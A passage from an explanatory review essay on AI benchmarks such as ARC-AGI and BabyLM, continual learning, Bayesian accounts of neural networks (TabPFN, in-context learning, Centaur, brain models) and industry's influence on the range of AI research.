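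The methods had also changed. The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA, used a small language model with 4 billion weights, trained on artificial puzzles. For each new puzzle, their system adjusted the model's weights on that puzzle's examples before answering, a technique called test-time training.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked system from 2026. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several copies of an open-weight language model write and test programs that turn the first grid into the second, and another process inspects and revises their answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tries a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. The system's weights don't change in response to the test games. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's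 public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices, including heavy compression to fit a model with 176 billion weights onto the permitted hardware.

AlexNot is at the other extreme. Case and Danger built it without a neural network to test how well a purely symbolic system could do. It scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about the same as the third-placed entry of 2025 scored on the private ones. It costs $0.000035 per puzzle, and a person can read every step of its reasoning. However, its makers wrote its pattern-matchers for core knowledge by hand, and Chollet's definition would count these as priors.

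Such differences in cost are common. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of methods, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

Some very small networks do surprisingly well with no pretraining. CompressARC, from 2025, has 76,000 weights and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, with the aim of finding the shortest description of the examples. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports reaching that score with a small transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest.

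These networks were not trained on any text from the internet, so their answers cannot have come from it. They are far less capable than Astra, but their scores are in some ways clearer evidence of learning.

### Whether high scores show general learning

Aguilera Briones raises the possibility that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. The test results give this some support. The successors of systems that did well on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025 scored below 1% when the puzzles became games. If the systems had acquired a general ability to learn new rules, more of it should have carried over. The harness caused part of the drop, but Sol's score of only 38.3% with its reasoning intact suggests that the harness did not cause all of it.

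Astra's result is harder to dismiss because its score came from private games that the foundation had designed to differ from the public ones. Astra also took fewer actions than people to learn them. But outsiders can't rule out that its developer trained it on a huge number of invented games with the same grid and keys.

The result would still have value after practice of this kind, since people who have played many video games also learn new ones faster. But its importance depends on how far the benefit extends. If a model practised on grid games and could then learn only other grid games, its skill would be broad but not general.

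Success at quite different tasks would be better evidence, and there is some. Before Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. The training text must contain a lot of advice about the popular original, so the task was moderately new at most. The new mathematics of autumn 2026 is further evidence, but mathematics is among the subjects models have practised most.

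In *ARC-AGI-3*, published in the spring, the foundation argued that current models can automate a domain if they have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on whether they are right. It considered the first condition strange, because human reasoning doesn't seem to depend on domain knowledge in the same way. Astra's success weakens the case for this condition, since the games require little knowledge that anyone could look up. It doesn't test the need for exact feedback, because players can see when they have completed a level.

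The foundation called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation and said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation's games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. Chollet has proposed a criterion for the whole series, which is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3's tasks fit that description for about six months. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

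### Words heard and tokens read

The games don't count the experience a player had before starting. A child hears between 2 million and 7 million words a year, or at most about 84 million by age 12. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which is 15 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. That is nearly 180,000 times the child's maximum.

Comparing the number of words a language model and a child learn from is unfair in both directions. The model learns law, medicine, programming and many languages, and no 12-year-old knows all of that. But a child also learns by seeing, touching and acting, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. A fairer test is to train a model on about as many words as a child encounters and examine only its grasp of language.

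Researchers have run such a test, called BabyLM, since 2023. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words, much of it children's books and transcribed speech. In one of the tests, the model has to pick the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". In the first year, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams gave their models easy text before hard text, as one might with a child, but this mostly failed.

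The best entry in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. The organisers also found that teams that used more computation generally did better. Teams were making up for scarce text by training their models on it many times, so for 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes. Children don't hear everything said around them ten times, although they may go over some of it in memory.

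BabyLM's results are strong evidence that neural networks don't need trillions of words to learn grammar. The extra text seems to provide knowledge of the world and the ability to follow instructions and reason about many subjects. Nobody has produced those from 100 million words.

Combining sight and sound can also reduce the amount of language a model needs. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. The network learned to match images from the video with what people were saying, using much the same method that ConVIRT used to match X-rays with reports. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its vocabulary was well short of a two-year-old's, but it learned from a tiny share of one child's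 experience and had no built-in knowledge of objects or people.

Under Chollet's definition, a model's intelligence depends heavily on whether its pretraining counts as experience. Astra learns more efficiently than the people the foundation tested if only the moves made in a new game count. If the trillions of words in its pretraining also count, the denominator becomes huge and Astra's intelligence is very low, despite the same perfect score. A person's earlier life would count too, but it contains much less experience. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to avoid this problem by using games on which earlier experience should be little help. Whether it succeeds depends on how much a model's general knowledge of games, programming and physics helps it guess the rules, which nobody has measured.

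The first way of counting is more relevant to someone who wants to use an AI system, since the developer pays for pretraining once and everyone benefits. The second matters more to a scientist who wants to know whether machines learn as people do. It also matters for subjects that don't have trillions of words written about them, such as a rare disease or the habits of one small company.

### Learning after training

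What a model learns while people use it can be stored in three places: the context, which is the text the model is currently processing; files, which the model can save and read again later; and the weights, which training can change. A conversation normally uses only the context, and an agent usually has files as well.

On ARC-AGI-3, Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games when it could keep its own reasoning, and Frieder's agents learned games using only context and files. In these cases at least, the systems had seemed unable to learn partly because they could not retain information.

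A model's context has a maximum length, and summarising it loses detail. Notes saved in files can hold more, but the model has to identify an old note as relevant before using it. Notes are also better for storing facts and plans than for storing skills.

Changing the weights would avoid these limits, but new training can damage old abilities. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested a way for a language model to teach itself. It works as follows:

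1. The model reads a passage and writes its own study material, such as a list of things that follow from the passage.
2. A short round of training changes its weights using that material.
3. The model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of study material that led to better answers.

The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training directly on the passage, and 47.0% after training on its improved study material. But as it studied one passage after another, it did worse on the earlier ones.

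*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that reduces forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate worked examples from another source, which may be very unlike anything it would write itself. The new method uses two copies of the same model, only one of which has a worked example in its context. The copy without the example attempts the task, and training moves its predictions, word by word, towards those of the copy with the example. Because the model learns from its own attempts, its weights need to change less. It learned new skills better and forgot less than with ordinary fine-tuning, and one model could learn several skills in succession without losing the earlier ones.

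This method trains a model to do unaided what it can already do with help from its context, roughly as practice does for a person. The experiments covered a handful of skills in models far smaller than the leading ones. An employee, by contrast, learns thousands of small things in a year, mostly without worked examples and often without finding out whether a decision was right.

Current systems may lack continual learning partly because of how companies sell models, as well as because of the limits of the methods. Companies serve one set of weights to millions of people. If the weights changed with every user, a company would have to keep a separate version for each of them, and could no longer assume that people were using the model it had tested for safety.

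ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test learning over long periods. A human attempt typically lasts seven or eight minutes, and the standard harness keeps a model's notes only until the end of the game. A person who plays nine games in an afternoon may well play the ninth better because of the practice, but Astra's weights didn't change from the first game to the last.

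## Whether large networks already perform probabilistic inference

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games while its weights stayed fixed, so it must have adjusted its predictions to what it had just seen. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner would make that adjustment. A network trained only to predict might therefore be performing, at least roughly, the inference that probabilistic models of mind describe. If so, supporters of those models and supporters of large networks disagree less than they seem to.

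### The problem and the mechanism

Thomas Griffiths, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Erin Grant and Thomas McCoy argued in 2024 that the success of deep learning does not undermine Bayesian models of thought. They rely on David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the mechanism that solves it. Marr wrote that nobody could understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because the shape of a wing makes sense only in terms of aerodynamics. Similarly, Bayes' rule describes the ideal way to learn from limited evidence, and a neural network is one mechanism that might approximate it.

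Both accounts can be true of one system, just as arithmetic and a circuit diagram can both explain a calculator. But they are compatible only if the mechanism produces something near the ideal answer, which researchers have to check for each system. Some people also doubt that the higher-level account adds anything. Griffiths (2010) says that people with this doubt often start from neural mechanisms, and that they see higher-level explanations as, at best, approximations to the truth about the mechanism.

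The argument also limits what Bayesians can claim about the mind. Tenenbaum and colleagues had proposed that human knowledge takes the form of trees, graphs and programs, whereas a network has only numerical weights. Griffiths and colleagues answer that such structures are mainly useful for specifying which hypotheses a learner favours before it sees the data. A network with the same preferences then counts as Bayesian, whatever form its knowledge takes. This makes the two approaches compatible, but only if Bayesians set aside their stronger claim that the mind contains programs.

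A description of the problem is useful for machines as well. Engineers know a language model's hardware, its sequence of matrix multiplications and its training objective, yet they fail to predict many of its abilities from these, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A Bayesian description has correctly predicted some of its mistakes. Suppose a model treats every task as guessing a probable answer from a clue:

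P(answer | clue) ∝ P(clue | answer) × P(answer)

If a language model favors probable text, it should do worse when the right answer is an unusual piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues found this in GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. It was also better at counting letters when there were 30 than when there were 29, and "30" appears over four times as often in ordinary text. OpenAI's later model o1 made fewer such mistakes but still showed the pattern.

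Griffiths and his co-authors also asked GPT-4 questions like those people answered in the 2006 study of everyday predictions, and worked out which priors would produce its answers. For film earnings, the best-fitting prior had a long tail, which implies predicting a total of about 1.8 times the film's takings so far. For a cake in the oven, it implies adding about 12.5 minutes, however long the cake has been baking. For lifespans, it was a bell curve with a mean of 79 years. These priors are sensible, and their shapes differ much as the distributions of the real quantities do. However, the method finds the priors by assuming that GPT-4 follows Bayes' rule, so it can't show that GPT-4 does.

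### How a network can learn to follow Bayes' rule

Ordinary training already has a Bayesian interpretation. Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss:

total loss = −log P(data | w) + λ Σ w²

Minimising this is the same as finding the most probable weights w under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, because taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns its product into a sum. But this gives a single set of weights, whereas full Bayesian inference averages the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. The difference can be large. In the number game, Tenenbaum's model matched people's ratings much less closely without averaging.

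Another kind of training produces the averaging too. Take a network that has to predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased:

1. A program picks a coin at random, with every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" equally likely, and tosses it five times.
2. The network sees four of the tosses and gives a probability for the fifth.
3. Training adjusts the weights to lower the usual loss, −log p, for what the fifth toss actually was.
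4. After millions of simulated coins, training stops. The network then sees four tosses of a real coin and predicts the next one without any retraining.

Among the simulated coins that came up heads three times in four, the fifth toss is heads two-thirds of the time. The network therefore gets the lowest average loss by answering 2/3, which is exactly what Bayes' rule gives for this prior. Nobody programmed the rule into it. The best possible predictions across a population of problems are simply the Bayesian ones, with that population as the prior. For a dataset D and a new case x, the ideal probability of a label y is

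q(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, h) × P(h | D)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h that the program might have used. A real network only approximates this, and its answers will be good only if real problems resemble the simulated ones.

### TabPFN

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a practical data-science tool built with this method. It works on tables, such as patient records with one row per patient and one column to predict. To make a training table, a program generates a random network of causes and effects, sends random numbers through it, and uses some of the network's points as columns. It may then blank out some cells or distort some columns, as happens in real data. TabPFN trained on about 100 million of these invented tables, which took two weeks on eight ordinary graphics cards. When a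 user gives it a real table with some values missing from the column to predict, it fills them in during a single pass.

Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with standard methods on 29 real classification tables, each with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed all of them, even when they were tuned for four hours. The strongest other single method was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. On a scale where the best method for each table gets 1 and the worst gets 0, TabPFN scored 0.939 and CatBoost 0.752, both with default settings. AutoGluon, which combines many methods, scored 0.914.

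That scale magnifies small differences. If AUC (the measure used for the pneumonia networks) ranges from 0.80 for the worst method to 0.90 for the best, a gap of 0.187 on this scale is a difference of less than 0.02 in AUC.

An independent test found gaps of about that size, but mostly in favor of established methods. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared version 2.5 of TabPFN with twelve established methods on twelve medical tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive for five years. The best established method did better than TabPFN on ten of the twelve tasks, usually by less than 0.02, and TabPFN's median running time was about 5.5 times as long. The comparison put TabPFN at somewhat of a disadvantage because the best of the twelve other methods was chosen after the results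 were known. The largest table also had 139,528 patients, more than the 100,000 rows that version 2.5 supports.

Shaktah and colleagues suspect that invented tables don't fully capture the noise and variety of clinical records. In Bayesian terms, TabPFN would have the wrong prior, which its developers can change by changing the program that generates the tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a change of this kind, favouring tables with many columns and tables whose rows come in groups. The company also doubled the width of the network. Version 3.5 came first overall on BeyondArena, a demanding set of tests, but conventional networks tuned for each table still did best on large tables and on predictions about a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. Predicting for a new period or group involves the same kind of distribution shift that made the pneumonia networks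 fail.

TabPFN weakens the old objection that Bayesian inference is too slow to be useful, since most of the computation happens during training. But to train it, people had to write a program that generates plausible tables, and nobody knows how to write one that generates plausible problems of every kind.

### Examples in a prompt

For a language model, the internet might serve as that program. Web pages differ in subject, style and format, and a model predicts the next word better if it can work out what kind of page it is reading. A user who types three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, has in effect started a page on which every line is a translation. If c stands for the kind of text, an ideal predictor would use

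P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(next word | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

Each example makes "translation" more probable relative to the alternatives, and the model seems to have learned a task although its weights haven't changed.

Sang Michael Xie, Aditi Raghunathan, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma developed this explanation in 2021. They proved that, under certain conditions, an ideal predictor learns from examples in this way even though a prompt strings together unrelated examples and so looks unlike any training document. They then trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text, in which each document followed one of five hidden sets of rules. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When every training document followed the same rules, the networks did not learn from examples. Pretraining loss did not fully capture differences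 in this ability, since a network with 16 layers had the same loss as one with 12 but was right about 85% of the time, compared with about 81%.

Five sets of rules are much simpler than the text on the internet. The claim that language models "do Bayesian inference" also needs care, because one version of it is true by definition. Any program that gives a probability to each next word also gives a probability to every possible text, and the probabilities it gives to what follows a prompt are conditional probabilities under that distribution. This is true even if the program predicts badly. The interesting version of the claim is that the model behaves as if it were weighing hypotheses about where the examples came from.

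Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested that claim in 2024, using a property that a Bayesian learner must have when the order of the examples doesn't matter. Its predictions can't drift, on average, when it merely imagines more data. After three heads in four tosses, the Bayesian probability of heads is 2/3. An imagined fifth toss would raise it to 5/7 if it came up heads and lower it to 4/7 if it came up tails, and the average is unchanged:

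(2/3) × (5/7) + (1/3) × (4/7) = 2/3

A model that tended to repeat itself might instead move to 0.9 after heads and 0.5 after tails. Its average prediction would then be 0.77, so it would have become more confident from evidence it had generated itself.

Falck and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, a series of simulated coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve or cases from a simplified diagnosis task. They had the models generate many continuations and checked whether the predictions drifted. The predictions often stayed steady over short continuations but drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in these models is not Bayesian. However, they tested for exact agreement with the theory, and a system can fail that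 test while still approximating Bayes' rule well enough to be useful.

Departing from Bayes' rule can be an advantage. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers to predict numbers from examples, with a different hidden formula for each task. When training included few formulas, the networks behaved like a Bayesian who believed that no others existed, and did badly on new ones. When it included many thousands, they stopped matching the Bayesian prediction for their training tasks, and as a result did nearly as well on new formulas as the ideal method for all possible formulas.

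### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

Linlu Qiu, Fei Sha and colleagues studied a task closer to everyday use. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, then learns which one the traveller preferred. A good assistant should gradually work out how much the traveller cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right about 81% of the time by the end. Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, was right about 37% of the time, barely better than guessing. Like most of the models in the study, it hardly improved after the first round.

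Training Gemma on the correct answers raised its final accuracy to about 61%. Training it instead on the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones, raised it to about 76%. Sensible guesses from limited evidence probably teach a model more about weighing evidence than correct answers that nobody could have known yet. After training only on flights, the model also got better at recommending hotels and products from an online shop.

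The flight experiment suggests that small language models can learn to revise their beliefs almost as well as an ideal reasoner, but that their usual training doesn't teach them to. Much stronger models have since appeared, and their results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show that they can revise a wrong idea about the rules. These results don't show that the models weigh the alternatives by Bayes' rule, though, because a player can win by testing one guess at a time.

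### Priors for language

McCoy and Griffiths (2025) gave a network the preferences of a Bayesian learner directly. Their example was learning formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "any sequence, repeated once". Bayesian programs can learn such rules from a few strings because they start with a prior that favours short grammars. Ordinary networks usually need far more examples.

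McCoy and Griffiths drew about 25,000 languages from such a prior. They then used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that let a network quickly learn any of the sampled languages. The network learned new formal languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian program, and it took at most a few minutes, while the program could take days. They also trained the network on several million words of English that adults had spoken to children, and it did slightly better than a network with ordinary starting weights.

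Unlike TabPFN, this network changes its weights when it learns something new, and the prior affects only their starting values. The network doesn't store the grammars as explicit rules, which supports Griffiths's view that structured models can describe a learner's preferences without describing what it stores. But the experiment doesn't explain where a child's preferences come from, and the small gain on real English is a reason not to expect too much from a prior over artificial languages.

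### From sentences to probabilistic programs

Lionel Wong, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues took a different route in *From Word Models to World Models* (2023). They use a language model only to translate. It turns each English sentence into a line of a probabilistic program, and separate software then does the inference. One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament, which works roughly like this:

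- Background knowledge, such as "some players are stronger than others", becomes code that gives each player a random strength.
- An observation, such as "Ann beat Ben", becomes a condition that rules out or plays down any run of the program that conflicts with it.
- A question, such as "Is Ann strong?", becomes a request for a probability.

Suppose each player is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong player always beats a weak one, and equal players each win half the time. Learning that Ann beat Ben raises the probability that she is strong from 50% to 75%. If we also learn that Ben is weak, the probability falls to 67%, because beating him was less of an achievement. If we learn instead that he is strong, it rises to 100%. The software always gets these answers right if the translation is right, and a person can read the program to see why.

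The 2023 work consists mainly of demonstrations, so it doesn't show how often the translation goes wrong. In 2025 Wong and a larger group had a language model read unfamiliar sports stories and write a new program for each. The programs' answers matched people's judgements better than language models' own answers did. The language model still has to select what goes into the program. Astra wrote its own symbolic rules for games without a separate inference system, so a capable model may come to both write the program and do the inference itself.

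### Centaur

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues asked whether a single network could predict human behaviour across experimental psychology. They collected 160 experiments on memory, gambling, learning and other subjects, with more than 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices. They described each experiment in plain English, then trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model with 70 billion weights, to predict what each participant did next. They called the result Centaur and published it in *Nature* in 2025.

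| Predictor | Average loss per choice | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' theories for particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama before this training | 0.58 | 56% |

These results are for participants who weren't in the training data. Centaur did better than the specialised theories in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison. It also handled a familiar task with a new story, a gambling task with three options instead of two, and a set of logic problems unlike anything in its special training.

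Critics replied that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. A tide table, for example, predicts high water without explaining what causes the tides. Jeffrey Bowers, who had earlier argued that Bayesian models could be made to fit almost any behaviour, worked with colleagues to test Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat 256. Since Centaur lacks the best-known limit of human memory, it has evidently learned to predict some human choices without sharing the mechanism behind them.

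Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur used the task instructions. When they replaced a task's description with an instruction to always choose a particular letter, Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. Centaur appears to rely on a shortcut. Participants tend to repeat themselves, so their earlier choices help to predict the next one whatever the task is. Networks trained to detect pneumonia had much the same fault when they relied on recognising the hospital.

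Both criticisms count against calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but it can still help people develop one. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory of how people choose between two products with several ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple written rule did not, and revised the rule until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The rule provides the explanation, and a good predictor helps by showing how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and therefore how much a theory has left to explain.

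### Models of the brain

Neuroscientists are having the same argument about recordings of brain activity. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, published by Meta in March 2026, presents TRIBE v2, a network trained on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. It predicts how the brain will respond to video, sound and language, including in people whose scans it was not trained on. Stanford University and Neuralink are among the others that have released or begun building such models this year, and The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach.

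The article covers a debate that Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault published in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on November 11. They disagreed over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick takes a sceptical view of prediction in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." Researchers, she said, would then have two things they don't understand instead of one. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises the related worry that a network with a huge number of weights may have no summary as short as Newton's laws, which can be used to explain to a child why someone on a swivel chair spins faster with their arms pulled in.

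Mariya Toneva is more hopeful. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), she agrees that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but proposes using them as biologists use mice or fruit flies. Researchers can alter a network in ways they could never alter a person, and see what changes. Pavlick's objection is weaker against this use, because a black box that researchers can inspect and modify is much easier to study than a brain. They would still need to confirm the results in a brain before drawing conclusions about how brains work.

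Researchers also disagree about whether general intelligence requires a body. Brunton contributed a statement called "The future of NeuroAI is embodied" to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of an August 2025 workshop. The report proposes that a body is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. That is weak evidence, since every agreed example is also a living animal. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* argues more narrowly, and more convincingly, that behaviour comes from a loop in which the brain moves the body, the body changes what the senses pick up, and the brain responds. A network that only predicts brain recordings doesn't by itself explain how that loop works. Pearl's distinction between seeing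 and doing applies here too. An experiment could test such a network by changing what an animal senses as it moves and checking whether the network still predicts the animal's brain activity.

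## Whether industry funding has crowded out cognitive science

Joshua Tenenbaum, a leader of the research on probabilistic models of mind, said in a 2017 interview that the history of backpropagation encouraged him. For decades it was clever mathematics with few practical results, until faster computers made it useful. He hoped the same would happen to his own ideas, "but it might take another couple decades". Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) open *A narrowing of AI research?* with this remark because they suspect that AI research is abandoning alternatives too early, partly under the influence of large companies.

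People who blame industry money for the slow progress of cognitive approaches are claiming that companies dominate AI research, that the range of methods has narrowed, and that cognitive science would have got further with equal support. Each claim needs its own evidence, because companies could dominate a field without narrowing it, and a field could narrow because the abandoned methods were worse.

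### How much of AI research companies control

The standard account of industry's rise in AI research is a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out. In 2021, the average company image-recognition model was 29 times as large as the average university one. That year companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI, while US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion. The company total includes much besides research and the government figure covers only one country, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

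More recent figures come mostly from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics. The two columns below don't always measure quite the same thing, so the rows show the general direction rather than exact changes.

| | Baseline | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who joined companies | 21% in 2004, almost 70% in 2020 | 62.75% in 2024 |
| Models built by companies | 11% of the largest in 2010, 96% in 2021 | 91.6% of notable ones in 2025 |
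| Papers involving companies | 22% at leading conferences in 2000, 38% in 2020 | 11.5% of all AI publications in 2024 |

Only one of the 95 notable models of 2025 listed by the research group Epoch AI came from a university working alone. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, using criteria such as record performance and historical importance, so the list favours expensive systems. Investment has grown, and Quartz puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out large state funds.

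Universities still write most of the papers (68.1%). The number of company papers among each year's 100 most-cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Secrecy probably explains part of this decline, since developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. A company that stops publishing may still have as much influence over what other researchers study, even though it is cited less.

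The movement of AI researchers from academia to industry has also slowed. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* reports that the share of new PhDs joining companies peaked at 77% in 2022, and that 31.59% stayed in academia in 2024. The number of new AI PhDs rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and according to Stanford HAI, all of the growth went to academia.

Companies dominate the building of large models. This doesn't obviously hurt cognitive science, much of which has never needed large models. Tenenbaum's number game, for example, needed only eight people and a list of hypotheses. If companies have held the field back, they have probably done so by attracting its potential recruits, changing what other researchers consider worth doing, or making large-scale computing too expensive for anyone who wanted to try cognitive models on bigger problems.

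### How researchers measure the range of methods

Klinger and colleagues examined whether research had narrowed, using papers posted on a large preprint server up to August 2020. An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur in the same abstracts into 750 topics. The researchers removed 193 topics that were too common to be informative and described each paper as a mixture of the rest.

They measured diversity in three ways, each with three different settings:

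- Balance is how evenly the papers are spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher total means more concentration. Four equal topics give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the total is 0.52.
- The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, however many papers each one has. A method with a handful of followers counts as much as the dominant one.
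- The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two ideas:

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two different topics, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is small if they often appear in the same papers. Suppose half of all papers are about recognising photographs and half are about recognising video, and the distance between the two topics is 0.2. The pair counts twice, once in each order, so D is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the video papers were about symbolic logic instead, with a distance of 0.9, D would be 0.45.

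The balance and Rao-Stirling measures of diversity rose strongly after 2012, as researchers applied deep learning to one subject after another, and then stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure levelled off earlier. Most of the results show that diversity stopped growing, and only some of the checks show that it declined.

Company papers were less diverse than the rest on all nine combinations of measure and setting. The researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 papers from each group, so the result doesn't merely reflect the smaller number of company papers. When they compared individual organisations, the difference was weaker on the Weitzman measure. Some of the organisations with the least diverse papers were leading American universities, including Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, where Tenenbaum works. The margins of error were wide, however, and these universities collaborate a great deal with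 companies.

Company papers received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. After adjusting for topic, year and other factors, the researchers' model still implies about twice as many citations for company papers, so the popularity of deep learning doesn't explain the whole difference.

In the study, topics associated with symbolic AI also lost much of their share, and topics from statistical machine learning, which include Bayesian inference, lost a little. Companies worked on both less than other organisations did. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the complaint about probabilistic models, but Bayesian statistics covers far more than theories of the mind.

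A topic's share of papers can also fall while the number of papers on it grows. If a topic goes from 5% of 10,000 papers to 2% of 50,000, the number of papers on it doubles from 500 to 1,000. AI research grew so fast in this period that 60% of the papers in the study date from after 2018. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may understate the range of ideas people are exploring. They also call their analysis descriptive, not causal, and suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies to see whether their topics change.

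### Newer measurements

The trend has continued by at least one measure. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of random pairs of papers, drawn from 2.5 million published from 2015 to 2025, and scored each pair from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. The average difference barely changed in mathematics and physics, but in computer science it fell almost in a straight line. The decline began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. The paper attributes it to the field concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

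This result covers the whole of computer science, which makes it harder to interpret. If AI's share of computer science papers doubled from 20% to 40%, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 16%. Papers would look more alike on average even if AI research stayed as varied as before.

Studies of AI conferences avoid that problem. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year mentioned language models in their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of that year's papers. Work on older problems, such as identifying the intended sense of an ambiguous word, has stalled or declined. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that by 2024 more than 60% of papers at language processing conferences were related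 to large language models, compared with over 20% at machine learning conferences and about 10% at computer vision conferences.

Some of the neglected ideas have reappeared within the dominant approach. Khanbayov and Kurban count 40 papers on world models in 2025, up from 4 in 2023. Keyword counts also can't show whether a field has given up its old questions or is using language models to study them. One researcher who writes about language models may be making them cheaper to run, while another uses them to write probabilistic programs.

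Conferences also publish only part of AI research. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds patterns consistent with a narrowing, but also that journals give more space than conferences to older methods such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. Stanford HAI counted about 11,500 publications on logic and reasoning in 2024 and 20,600 on knowledge-based systems. These are a small part of the field's 258,000 publications, but research on both topics continues.

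The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the claim that industry funding has crowded out cognitive science. AI research has concentrated heavily on deep learning and, since 2022, on language models, most visibly at the top conferences, but nobody has shown how much of this concentration companies caused.

### Why researchers converge on the same methods

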